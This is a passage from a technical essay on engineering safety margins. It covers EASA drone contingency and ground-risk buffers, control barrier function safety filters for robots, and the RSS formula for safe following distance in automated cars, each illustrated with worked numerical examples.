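The fourth term is the reaction distance, the ground the drone covers before braking starts. EASA suggests a reaction time of 1 s for a human pilot and accepts a shorter one for a geofence, software that acts automatically when the drone reaches a set line.

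The last term is the stopping distance. A multirotor drone brakes by leaning back, which points part of its thrust against its motion while the rest holds up its weight. At an angle θ, the horizontal part is tan θ times the weight, so the drone slows at g·tan θ. A vehicle that slows at a steady rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which gives the term in the formula. EASA restricts this term to angles of up to 45° and to drones with a maximum thrust of at least twice their weight.

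Take a drone that flies at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes at 30°. It slows at 5.7 m/s² and needs 19.9 m to stop. With the suggested errors and a reaction time of 1 s, the sum is

3 + 3 + 1 + 15 + 19.9 = 41.9 m.

Only 7 of the 42 metres come from uncertainty about position. The other 35 are the distance the drone is expected to cover if it crosses the inner edge at full speed.

A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so EASA uses its turning radius instead of a stopping distance. At 30 m/s and a bank angle of 30°, this radius is 159 m, and the contingency volume has to be 196 m wide.

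The formula omits several effects. Air resistance shortens the real stopping distance. But a drone in fast forward flight leans forward and must tilt back before it can brake fully. If tilting back takes the equivalent of half a second at full speed, it adds 7.5 m. The formula also omits wind. A tailwind that adds 3 m/s to the speed the operator entered raises the distance from 42 m to about 54 m. EASA's sample form has a line for additional distance, where an operator could allow for this, but the sample sets it to zero. The same form lists a contingency distance of 34.5 m, although the formula gives 19.6 m for the form's inputs, so an operator should not copy the figure.

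### What a small site loses

An operator with a fixed site plans the flight area by measuring inwards from the site's edge. On a square site 200 m across, a strip of 41.9 m on each side leaves a square about 116 m across for normal flight, or 34% of the area. If the operational volume fills the site, the ground risk buffer falls on neighbouring land, and the operator must count the people there when assessing the risk.

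The buffer may also have to fit inside the site, for example because the operator has promised that only people involved in the flight will be on the ground below. If the buffer is 40 m wide, the square for normal flight shrinks to 36 m across, which is 3% of the site, and the two margins take up the rest.

Smaller sites lose a larger share of their area, because the strip is the same width whatever the size of the site. With the contingency volume alone, a 500 m square keeps 69% of its area and a 1 km square keeps 84%. An obstacle in the middle of the site also reduces the usable area, since EASA wants operators to surround any excluded spot with the same zones. At 15 m/s and with a 40 m ground buffer, a single protected point removes a circle 164 m across.

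At the low bridge, the best way to shrink the margin was to measure better. Here that helps less than almost anything else the operator could do:

| Change to the 15 m/s example | Contingency distance | Share of the 200 m site left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 m | 34% |
| Perfect positioning, position-keeping and map | 34.9 m | 42% |
| Braking at 45° instead of 30° | 33.5 m | 44% |
| Reaction in 0.2 s instead of 1 s | 29.9 m | 49% |
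| Flying at 10 m/s instead of 15 m/s | 25.8 m | 55% |

Slowing down helps most because the reaction distance grows with speed and the stopping distance grows with the square of speed. An operator who is short of space can therefore fly slower and use a smaller buffer. The drone could still fly fast in the middle of the site and slow down towards the edge, which is roughly how software safety filters stop a vehicle at a limit.

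### Adding worst cases

The contingency formula adds the errors as if they always pointed in the same direction. If the three errors are independent, they combine as the truck's and the bridge's did, to √(3² + 3² + 1²) = 4.4 m instead of 7 m. At 15 m/s the choice of method hardly matters, since saving 2.6 m raises the share of the 200 m site left for flight only from 34% to 37%. At 3 m/s, the lowest speed that EASA considers realistic for this type of drone, the errors make up 7 m of the 10.8 m contingency distance, and combining them statistically would cut that distance by about a quarter.

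An operator who wanted to do this would also have to know how often the error may exceed 3 m, which EASA does not state. If the errors are normally distributed and the suggested values are one standard deviation, the combined error has a standard deviation of 4.4 m and exceeds 7 m in the outward direction about 5% of the time. If the values are two standard deviations, it does so about 0.07% of the time. Whether simple addition is cautious therefore depends on how the values are defined.

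Engineers in satellite navigation do this more carefully. Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* describes position estimates in which each source of error has its own variance. These sources include faults in the satellites' orbits and clocks, delays in the atmosphere, and reflections and noise near the receiver. "Overbounding" means replacing the real error distribution with a deliberately wider one to allow for rare large errors. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Framework for Determining Lateral Minimum Separation Distance Using ADS-B Information* that conventional distances between aircraft are too large for dense urban air traffic, and they use a risk assessment to set the distance.

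Some drone errors are probably not independent. If the map is a metre out along one edge, it is a metre out on every flight, so averaging over flights won't remove the error. Tall buildings can block and reflect satellite signals, which may make positioning less accurate in the same places where the drone faces gusts. In such places, an operator does better to add the errors than to combine them as if they were independent.

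The 42 m buffer may also be generous because the drone uses all of it only if it crosses the inner edge straight outwards at full speed, the pilot takes the full second to react, and the errors reach their limits at the same time. A statistical method could allow a smaller buffer by accounting for how rarely this happens, but it would need records of how often drones cross the inner edge and how fast.

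EASA supplies no such records. It presents the 1 s and the 3 m as assumptions, which operators may replace with real values if they have evidence. In the same formulas, it does attribute one distance to practical tests, the farthest at which a pilot can still see which way a drone is pointing. Published tests of overshoot with different drones, winds and pilots would be more useful than a better way of adding up the assumed values.

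### How far a falling drone travels

The ground risk buffer must be wide enough that a drone leaving the operational volume comes down inside it. The simplest way to size it is the 1:1 rule, which makes the buffer as wide as the operational volume is high. EASA also adds half the drone's width. For a multirotor 1.5 m across, with an operational volume 113.1 m high, the buffer is then 113.85 m wide.

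An operator can instead calculate how far the drone would travel if its motors stopped. Without air resistance, a fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds and the drone keeps its horizontal speed. From 113.1 m the fall takes 4.8 s, so at 10 m/s the drone lands about 48 m away. Adding half the drone's width gives 48.77 m, less than half the distance under the 1:1 rule. EASA lets operators of rotary-wing drones use such a ballistic calculation to justify a smaller buffer, if the authority accepts it.

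Building codes usually err on the safe side when they simplify, but the 1:1 rule does not do so close to the ground. It gives a shorter distance than the ballistic calculation below a height of 2v²/g, which is about 20 m for a drone at 10 m/s and 46 m at 15 m/s. For a drone 1 m across, the 1:1 rule allows the small site's 40 m buffer for an operational volume up to 39.5 m high, but in the ballistic calculation a drone that falls from that height at 15 m/s lands 43 m away.

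That height includes a contingency margin. At 15 m/s, EASA's vertical formula adds 23 m above the planned ceiling to cover altimeter error, reaction time and the climb as the drone converts its speed into height. An operator with a 40 m buffer under the 1:1 rule can therefore plan to fly no higher than about 16 m.

In the ballistic formula, the motors stop exactly at the edge, so if the cut-off comes a second late, a drone flying at 15 m/s lands 15 m further out. The CAA's rules require the crew to start emergency procedures before the drone crosses the edge, while EASA wants them to start as soon as the drone reaches it. Neither leaves much time, because in the 15 m/s example a drone that fails to brake crosses the whole stopping distance in 1.3 s, and a pilot who takes 1 s to react has 0.3 s left to notice the failure.

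The buffer depends just as much on what the drone does after the cut-off. EASA gives the example of a fixed-wing drone flying at 30 m/s in an operational volume about 150 m high. If the operator only switches off the motor, the drone glides 20 m forward for every metre it sinks and needs a buffer of almost 3 km. If the control surfaces also lock in a position that prevents gliding, 151 m is enough.

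A parachute can make the buffer larger, even though the drone hits the ground more gently. If the 15 m/s drone opens a parachute within 1 s at a height of 39.5 m, then sinks at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind, it travels 15 m before the parachute opens and drifts 63 m afterwards. The buffer would have to be 78 m wide instead of 40 m.

### Drones that fly away

These calculations all assume that the drone comes down when it fails. After some failures, however, it stays in the air under power until its battery is empty. EASA calls this a fly-away if the drone is leaving the operational volume and no procedure can regain control of it. With the minimum reach of 5 km, the drone could crash anywhere in an area of about 80 km². That is about 2,000 times the area of the 200 m site, and no operator could keep a buffer that large clear of people.

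The rules therefore require containment, meaning technical and operational measures that make the drone unlikely to leave the operational volume and end the flight if it does. At the low and medium levels of containment, the chance that the drone leaves the volume must be below 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. At the high level, it must be below 1 in 10,000. Alternatively, the designer can show that no single failure of a specified likelihood could take the drone out of the volume. At all three levels, the crew or an automatic system must start ending the flight as soon as the drone leaves.

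The medium and high levels also require that no single failure, in the drone or in an outside system it depends on, can take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. This matters because a geofence often relies on the same satellite receiver as the autopilot. If the receiver reports a position 200 m from the true one, the autopilot steers the drone out of the site and the geofence does not react. A separate system that can end the flight without that receiver would help whatever the size of the error, while a wider buffer would help only if it were wider than the error.

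The containment level an operator needs depends on the people in the adjacent area and on how reliable the operation is. SORA grades operations from I to VI, and higher grades require more evidence that the crew will stay in control. For a drone up to 1 m across in the two lowest grades, low containment is enough if the adjacent area averages fewer than 50,000 people per km² and there is no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 within 1 km of the operational volume. A larger crowd raises the requirement to medium, and one of more than 400,000 raises it to high. In the top three grades, low containment is enough in all these cases. EASA treats the direction of a fly-away as random, so it uses the average population density of the adjacent area. For the operational volume and the ground buffer, it uses the highest density.

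Containment and the buffer also affect each other. At the medium and high containment levels, operators must allow in the buffer for wind, delays and how the drone behaves when the cut-off triggers. This can widen the buffer into a more densely populated area, in which case the operator must reassess the ground risk. EASA also tells operators not to enlarge the operational volume with space they don't intend to use just to change which people count as neighbours.

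It is hard to prove by flying that a drone exits less than once in 1,000 hours. If there are no exits in n hours, one can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n per hour, so the proof takes about 3,000 hours without an exit. Proving a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 hours. EASA uses the same arithmetic when it lets designers show by test flights that crews rarely lose control. It asks for 30, 300 and 3,000 hours in the three lowest grades and considers the method unfeasible above them. At the low level of containment, the applicant can simply declare that the drone meets the requirement, though the authority may ask for evidence. At the high level, EASA itself verifies the design.

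Software errors fall partly outside these rates, much as gross errors fall outside the calculated failure probabilities of buildings. EASA doesn't count an error as a failure, although an error may cause one. At the medium and high levels, it asks designers of software that could send a drone beyond the ground buffer to follow a recognised development standard.

An operator can also tie the drone to the ground. A tether works without satellites, software or a pilot's reactions, and its length sets how far the drone can go. The line needs to be stronger than the largest load expected in service, including loads after a failure. EASA sets this safety factor at 1.5, the same as for aircraft wings.

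## Margins in control barrier functions

A drone that slows as it nears the edge of its site can use a narrower buffer zone. Engineers get this behaviour from a safety filter, which is software between a machine's controller and its motors. The filter passes most commands through unchanged and alters those that would take the machine out of its permitted area.

Many safety filters use a control barrier function. Aaron Ames and his co-authors set out the method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) and demonstrated it on cruise control and lane keeping. According to the overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), engineers have since used it on teams of robots, quadrotors and walking robots. Researchers have also begun to try barrier methods inside language models.

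### The function and the filter

A control barrier function, written h, turns the state of a machine (its position, speed and so on) into a single number that is at least zero exactly when the state is safe. The boundary is where h = 0. The filter lets h fall only at a limited rate, and the limit depends on h itself:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant with units of 1/s. h may fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly close to it, and not at all on it.

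At each moment the filter computes the command u that meets this condition and differs as little as possible from the desired command u_d:

minimise ‖u − u_d‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

A computer can solve this small problem again and again while the machine moves.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at a commanded speed u, and h is its distance from the wall. Then h falls at the rate u, and the condition becomes u ≤ γh. With γ = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m away and up to 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m. If the planner commands 1 m/s throughout, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 1 m from the wall. The filter then slows the robot, so the distance shrinks to 37 cm after one second and 5 cm after three, and in theory the robot never reaches the wall. The filter doesn't change commands to back away.

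A larger γ lets the robot keep its speed for longer and then brake harder. A robot that follows the limit u = γh slows at γ times its current speed, so at 1 m/s it brakes at 1 m/s² with γ = 1 and at 4 m/s² with γ = 4. The drone in the earlier example flew at 15 m/s and could brake at 5.7 m/s², so its γ could be at most 0.38 per second. It would start braking about 40 m from the edge, which is twice its stopping distance, because under this rule it brakes hard at first and then more gently. The choice of γ therefore reduces speed somewhat even before anyone adds a margin for errors.

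### What the theorem needs

The central theorem applies to systems in which some available command always meets the condition. If such a system starts in a safe state, and its controller always meets the condition and varies smoothly enough with the state, the system stays safe for as long as it runs. This is because the condition prevents h from decreasing when h = 0.

The condition also applies outside the safe set, where h is negative. There −α(h) is positive, so h must rise and the system moves back towards the safe set. Partly for this reason, a plain barrier function tolerates some small errors in the model. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) studied this property in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*.

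The proof assumes that the engineer has an exact model, because the filter uses it to calculate how a command will change h. It assumes that the filter receives the exact state, because h depends on it. And it assumes enough control authority, meaning that the motors or brakes can deliver a command that meets the condition. Real robots fall short on all of these, and engineers compensate by demanding more than the theorem requires. They add a term σ to the condition:

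dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + σ,

where dh/dt now stands for the model's prediction. This term is the margin. It is measured in the units of h per second, so for the robot at the wall it is a speed.

### Twenty centimetres past the wall

Suppose that something, such as a sloping floor, pushes the robot towards the wall at up to w = 0.2 m/s, and that the filter does not account for it. Replace the wall with a line painted on the floor, so that the robot can go past it. The robot's command is at most γh, but its distance to the line can fall at up to γh + w. When the robot reaches the line, its command is zero and the push still carries it forward. It comes to rest where the filter's command to back up cancels the push, at h = −w/γ. With γ = 1 per second, this is 0.2 m past the line. A robot that started 2 m away and drove at the limit would cross the line after 2.4 seconds.

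Now the engineer cuts the permitted speed to γh − w. Under the full push the distance falls at γh, as in the example without a push, and the robot never crosses. But if the floor is level and nothing pushes, the robot stops where its permitted speed reaches zero, at h = w/γ, which is 0.2 m short. In general, a robot with a margin of m that meets a steady push of d comes to rest at a distance of (m − d)/γ from the line:

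| Margin taken off the speed | No push | Push of 0.1 m/s | Push of 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at the line | 10 cm past | 20 cm past |
| 0.1 m/s | 10 cm short | at the line | 10 cm past |
| 0.2 m/s | 20 cm short | 10 cm short | at the line |
| 0.4 m/s | 40 cm short | 30 cm short | 20 cm short |

The margin also slows the robot's approach. Driving at the limit from 2 m away on a level floor, a robot gets within 50 cm of the line in 1.4 seconds without a margin and 1.8 seconds with a margin of 0.2 m/s. It gets within 25 cm in 2.1 seconds without the margin and 3.6 seconds with it. With the margin, it never reaches a socket 15 cm from the wall.

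Raising γ to 4 per second would shrink the gap from 20 cm to 5 cm, but only if the robot can brake four times as hard. Better brakes therefore allow a smaller gap, even though they don't weaken the push.

### A bound on the model's error

For more complicated machines, the simplest margin assumes that the true rate of change of the state differs from the model's by at most p. The margin is then

σ = ‖∇h‖·p,

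where ‖∇h‖ is the steepness of h, the most that h can change when the state changes by one unit. At the wall the steepness is 1 and the margin is p, the same as the 0.2 m/s above. This is the worst case, as if the error always pushed straight at the boundary.

Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, simulated the effect of choosing the wrong p. In the simulation, a controller balanced an upside-down pendulum, a 2 kg weight on a 1 m rod, while a horizontal force of up to 2 N pushed it one way, then the other. The safe set limits the pendulum's lean and the speed of the lean together, allowing a lean of at most about 17 degrees. The pendulum stayed in the safe set with the correct p, left it with half that value, and stayed in a smaller region well inside it with double.

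They also derived a formula for the size of such mistakes. A parameterized barrier function is h − h\*, where h\* is the level that h cannot fall below, given the margin and the true error. A negative h\* measures how far the system may go past the boundary, and a positive one measures how much of the safe set the system gives up. For the wall, h\* is the margin minus the largest push, all divided by γ. For the pendulum, with their parameters, the halved estimate gives an h\* of about −0.67, which allows a lean of up to 21 degrees. The doubled estimate gives about 0.34, which limits the lean to 13 degrees and shrinks the set of allowed combinations of lean and speed by a third.

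Sometimes the error grows with the command, for example when a motor delivers between 80% and 120% of what the software asks for. For this case Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, subtract a margin proportional to the command:

σ = θ·‖u‖·s.

Here s measures how strongly a command affects h, and θ is half the width of the range divided by its midpoint, which is 0.2 for this motor. For the robot approaching the wall, the condition becomes u ≤ γh/1.2, which is a safety factor of 1.2 on the speed. Unlike the fixed margin, this factor still lets the robot creep right up to the wall, though the approach takes 20% longer. But it doesn't protect against the sloping floor, because the permitted speed at the wall is zero with or without it.

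### Margins that shrink away from the boundary

Engineers often have no reliable value for p. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) simulates an automated truck with a single disturbance term that covers rolling resistance, air drag, powertrain behaviour, and delays in sensing, computing and communication. An engineer is unlikely to have a tight bound on the sum of these effects.

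Under a second approach, input-to-state safety, the engineer picks a margin first and works out afterwards how far past the boundary the system could go. The margin is

σ = ‖∇h‖²/ε,

where ε is a positive number that the engineer chooses, and a smaller ε means a larger margin. If the error turns out to be at most p, and α(h) = γh, then h never falls below −εp²/(4γ). The filter runs without any value for p. The engineer needs one only to calculate the guarantee.

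This guarantee can be too pessimistic. At the wall, ε = 5 gives a margin of 1/5 = 0.2 m/s. Against a push of 0.2 m/s, the formula allows the robot to go 5 × 0.04 / 4 = 0.05 m past the line, but the table shows that it stops at the line. Alan and colleagues show that their parameterized function gives a tighter bound, which for the wall is the correct value, h\* = 0. The older formula always gives a negative level, so it cannot be used to show that a margin is large enough, or larger than necessary.

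Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prefer the worst-case approach. They acknowledge that input-to-state safety generally reduces performance less, but it tends to allow small violations, which they consider potentially unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

Both approaches can use a margin that shrinks as h grows, because the proof needs the full margin only on the boundary. In the tunable version of input-to-state safety, ε grows with h, for instance as ε₀·e^(λh), and the margin shrinks at the same rate. Suppose the robot's margin is 0.2·e^(−4h) m/s, with h in metres. Half a metre from the line, the margin is less than 0.03 m/s and hardly slows the robot. The robot still never crosses the line under the full push, because the margin has its full value at the line. On a level floor, it now stops 12 cm short of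 the line instead of 20 cm.

In the pendulum simulation, Alan and colleagues compared a constant ε of 1 with one that grew as e^(4h). The pendulum stayed within the safe set in both runs but used more of it with the growing ε. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022), they report that this change also improved the performance of a real automated truck.

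A shrinking margin restricts the robot less, but lets it get close to the boundary before the filter reacts strongly. This is harmless as long as the robot can carry out the stricter command in the time left. At the wall, it must switch from driving forwards to reversing at 0.2 m/s over the last few centimetres.

### When the robot misjudges where it is

If the robot's rangefinder reads 10 cm too far, the filter permits a speed of γ(h + 0.1) and the robot comes to rest 10 cm past the line. Raising γ helps against a push but not against this sensor error. Subtracting a margin of γ times the sensor error, here 0.1 m/s, from the permitted speed prevents this overshoot.

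An engineer who expects both faults has to add both margins. The robot then stops up to w/γ + δ short of the wall, where δ is the largest sensor error. In the example, it stops 30 cm short on a level floor with an accurate rangefinder. Like EASA's formula for drones, this method adds the worst cases as if they always occurred together.

In the general case, an older method called the measurement-robust control barrier function requires the engineer to know δ. It uses the margin

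σ = δ·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃·‖u‖),

in which the three constants limit how steeply each part of the condition can change with the state. For the wall, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is γ, which gives γδ again.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a margin that does not contain δ:

σ = k₁·s + k₂·s²,

where s is again the strength of the command's effect on h. They assume that the estimated state is never more than some δ from the true one. They prove that the system stays in the original safe set while δ is below a threshold, and in a slightly larger set for errors somewhat above it. In their analysis of errors in the motors' output, k₁ sets the threshold and k₂ sets how quickly the set grows beyond it. If the commands have no limits, this margin is available for any system that has an ordinary control barrier function. The measurement-robust version may not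 exist for some of them.

They tested it on a simulated robot in a corridor that reached 1 m to either side of the centre line. The robot tried to follow a path that swung 2 m to either side, so the filter had to intervene on every swing. They also corrupted its state estimate so that the robot always appeared farther inside the corridor than it was. The plain filter failed with errors as small as 0.1. With only the squared term, as in input-to-state safety, the robot still left the corridor, but by less. With both terms and large enough constants, it stayed inside at an error of 0.25.

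The margin restricted the robot too much when the error was small. With k₁ = k₂ = 2 and an error of only 0.1, the robot stayed close to the centre line and hardly followed its path. The engineers also simulated keeping a Segway upright with an error of 0.2, and again only the filter with the margin kept it within the safe set.

A larger margin against sensor errors can even protect less, whereas an excessive margin at the low bridge caused at worst an unnecessary detour. When the constants are very large, tiny changes in the estimated state sharply change the permitted command, so a small sensor error causes a large command error. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore advise engineers to start with small constants and raise them only until the filter is robust enough without becoming too sensitive.

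### No command left

A margin can also rule out every command. Suppose the robot drives down a corridor and an unpredictable push of up to 0.2 m/s can come from either side. With γ = 1 per second, it may approach the left wall at no more than (h₁ − 0.2) m/s and the right wall at no more than (h₂ − 0.2) m/s, where h₁ and h₂ are its distances from the two walls in metres. In the middle of a corridor with 30 cm of free width, the robot is 15 cm from each wall, so it has to move away from both walls at 0.05 m/s or more, which is impossible.

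This filter requires a free width of at least 2w/γ, or 40 cm. In a 2 m corridor, the margins take up a fifth of the width even on a calm day. In a 40 cm corridor they take up all of it, and in anything narrower the filter has no solution, so the programmer must decide in advance what the robot does instead. Dropping the margin may be sensible, but it removes the protection where the robot has the least room.

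A filter can be infeasible even when the situation is safe. With γ = 2 per second, the robot needs only 20 cm, so it can pass through the 30 cm corridor if its motors can react that fast. Weak motors are a more serious problem. To stay out of the wall against a push of 0.2 m/s, the robot has to drive away from it at 0.2 m/s. If it can manage only 0.15 m/s, no choice of γ or margin will keep it from hitting the wall.

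Many of the proofs assume that this problem does not arise. Buch and colleagues, for example, assume that the limits on the commands are loose enough to maintain safety despite the error. Freire and colleagues instead build h so that a permitted command always exists. They begin with a controller that can hold the machine at a chosen resting point, and define h by predicting the whole path to that point. A state counts as safe only if a tube around this path, containing every path the disturbance could produce, stays clear of every obstacle. If nothing better is available, the filter can keep the same resting point and let the controller continue towards it.

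The tube widens along the path up to a limit equal to the strength of the disturbance divided by the rate at which the controller pulls the machine back to its path. This limit is a more general form of the wall's w/γ. The method therefore loses the same space, but the engineer accounts for this loss when defining the safe set, and the filter is not left with no allowed command halfway down a corridor.

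### Learning the margin on the job

All these margins rely on an engineer's guess about the size of the errors, and a cautious guess slows the robot on every run. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) presents a method in which the robot starts with a cautious margin and reduces it as data come in.

Their filter works in discrete time steps. The model predicts the next value of h, and the filter requires

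predicted h − c ≥ (1 − γ)·current h,

where c is the margin and γ is now the fraction of h that the robot may use up in one step. After each step the software records the loss, which is how far the real h fell below the prediction. If the robot at the wall updated its command ten times a second, a push of 0.2 m/s would cause a loss of 2 cm per step. A margin c works on a given step if the loss is no larger than c.

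The software tests a list of smaller candidate margins at the same time. For each one, it tries to refute the hypothesis that the loss exceeds the margin with a probability of at least, for example, 10% on every step. It keeps a score that starts at 1. In the paper's example, the software multiplies the score by 1.05 after a step where the loss stays within the margin and by 0.55 after a step where it doesn't. If the hypothesis is true, the score cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The software can therefore check the score after every step without weakening the guarantee, unlike with an ordinary significance test. A run of 62 steps within the margin raises the score from 1 to above 20. One exceedance cancels the gain from about 12 steps within the margin.

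A certificate obtained this way covers only past conditions, and the robot may since have driven into a rougher part of the building. The method therefore needs a bound on how much the risk can rise as the position, commands and disturbance change. The engineer must also know a cautious margin that always works and always leaves at least one permitted command. When the possible rise in risk reaches the allowance the engineer set aside, the certificate lapses, and the robot returns to the cautious margin unless another certified margin is still usable.

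One simulation tested a robot in a maze, with 200 runs per method. It allowed a 30% chance per step that the loss would exceed the margin, and a 20% chance that this guarantee would fail at some point in a run.

| Filter | Average margin, as a share of the cautious one | Time to finish | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 42.2 s | 55.7% |
| Zero margin | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
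| Learned margin, detailed limits on the rise in risk | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Learned margin, simple limits | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% |
| Cautious margin | 1 | 54.4 s | 0% |

The cautious margin added 5.7 seconds compared with no margin. The best learned version removed 3.1 of those seconds by using detailed knowledge of the walls and of how the disturbance could change. With simpler limits on the rise in risk, the certificates rarely stayed valid, and the robot drove almost as slowly as it would have without learning.

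A step breaks the barrier condition when h falls faster than the rule allows, which often happens far from any wall, so a violation is not necessarily a collision. Quantile tracking, a rival method, finished in 51.2 seconds and broke the condition on 8.0% of steps. It is designed only to keep the long-run average of exceedances at 30%, and in 65.5% of its runs the estimated risk may have gone above 30% at some point. This happened in none of the runs with learned margins.

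The guarantee is weak at these settings. Trakas and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that the robot leaves the safe set at any time during a run. With a 30% risk per step, this limit reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible certificate, so it gives no guarantee for a whole run. The limit is pessimistic, since most exceedances do not lead out of the safe set. To keep the chance of any exceedance over 1,000 steps down to 5%, the risk per step has to be about 1 in 20,000. Certifying that risk with 95% confidence takes some 60,000 steps without an exceedance. The same arithmetic applies to proving that a drone rarely leaves its volume, but a robot that takes ten steps a second completes 60,000 steps in under two hours.

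### When h is wrong

Suppose a glass panel stands half a metre in front of the wall, and the robot's map does not include it. The filter calculates h as the distance to the wall, and every assumption in the theorem holds. The motors and position are exact, and the push never exceeds 0.2 m/s. With the full margin of 0.2 m/s, the robot may hit the glass at a commanded speed of 0.3 m/s. A margin of 0.5 m/s would have stopped it in front of the panel, but only by luck, because nobody would choose that margin for a push of at most 0.2 m/s. Learning from data would not help either, because the loss measures how well the model predicts h, and here the predictions are perfect.

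An engineer can also go wrong by leaving out part of the motion. The example assumed that the robot can change its speed instantly, but real motors produce acceleration. A robot moving towards the wall at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 50 cm to stop, so it cannot stop in time if the wall is 10 cm away. The distance is still positive, so an h based only on distance counts this state as safe. For such a robot, distance alone is not a control barrier function, because no command affects it immediately. An engineer could instead use the distance minus the braking distance. The maze robot's function allowed for braking, and the corridor robot's function included its speed towards the wall.

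The new function depends on an estimate of how hard the robot can brake. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s. The function then wrongly classifies states between 50 cm and 1 m from the wall as safe at that speed, and a margin sized for a push of 0.2 m/s is not designed to cover this error.

A correct h is hard to find for complicated machines. Freire and colleagues describe three options. One method computes the safe set systematically but becomes impractical for systems with many variables, and another is generally limited to systems whose equations are polynomials. Engineers can also train a neural network to represent h, which works on more kinds of machine but usually provides no guarantee and allows some mild violations. A learned h may be wrong in states nobody has checked, and a margin tuned on the states the robot has visited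 gives no protection there.

An engineer also has to decide which states count as unsafe before writing down h. For a wall, contact is unsafe. For a robot that passes people in a hospital corridor, the engineer might define h as the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. The filter will then enforce the half metre precisely, but the figure comes from the engineer's judgement of how close is too close, and no theorem about h can show whether it is right.

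## Safe following distance for automated cars

Unlike the engineer of the hospital robot, the engineer of an automated car must follow a law on following distance, but the law doesn't specify a number. German drivers must, as a rule, keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, imposes the same duty. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which translates such rules into logic, notes that it is unclear how hard a driver should expect the vehicle ahead to brake.

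At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a gap of 5 m clearly breaks the rule and a gap of 200 m clearly satisfies it. Many gaps in between are borderline, and the car's software still has to choose a gap.

### From reasonable care to a formula

The best-known way of choosing a safe following distance is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take "reasonable care" when their acts could harm others. Courts work out what this means case by case, after accidents. A car's software needs an answer beforehand, so RSS offers one interpretation of the duty in mathematical form. Its designers want the interpretation to match how people understand the law, to keep cars from driving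 so defensively that they block traffic, and to let engineers prove that a car follows it.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors ask for proof of safety because test drives can't provide enough evidence. American drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the researchers think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

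Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is designed to guarantee that an automated car will not cause an accident. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. The guarantee rests on five rules: the car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on the right of way, must take care where visibility is limited, and must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

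The first rule leads to the formula for the gap. Suppose the front car brakes suddenly, at a rate of at most b_f. The rear car needs a reaction time ρ before it brakes, and at worst it is accelerating at a rate a during that time. It travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r. By the rule that gave the drone's stopping distance, it needs another (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) to stop. The front car meanwhile travels v_f² / (2·b_f). The gap has to cover the difference:

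d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f).

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Once the actual gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is long enough again.

The proof works by induction. A car that starts with a safe gap either keeps it, restores it by braking, or stops without a collision, so each new episode also starts from a safe state. The software therefore only has to check the current gap and speeds. Engineers could use the actual gap minus d much as they use the function h in a robot's safety filter, since both are at least zero while the state is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of the proof for cars in a single lane.

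Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a case that the formula does not cover in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the study. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a required gap of zero when the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 s. But the front car starts slowing half a second earlier, and the gap shrinks by 2.4 m before the rear car's stronger braking makes up for the delay. The formula compares only where the cars stop, so it misses a collision that happens before then. Koopman and his co-authors added a term for this case.

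### 83 metres or 21

Let both cars drive at 30 m/s, with the same reaction time of 0.5 s and acceleration of 3 m/s². If the engineer assumes that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8, the required gap is

15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 = about 83 m.

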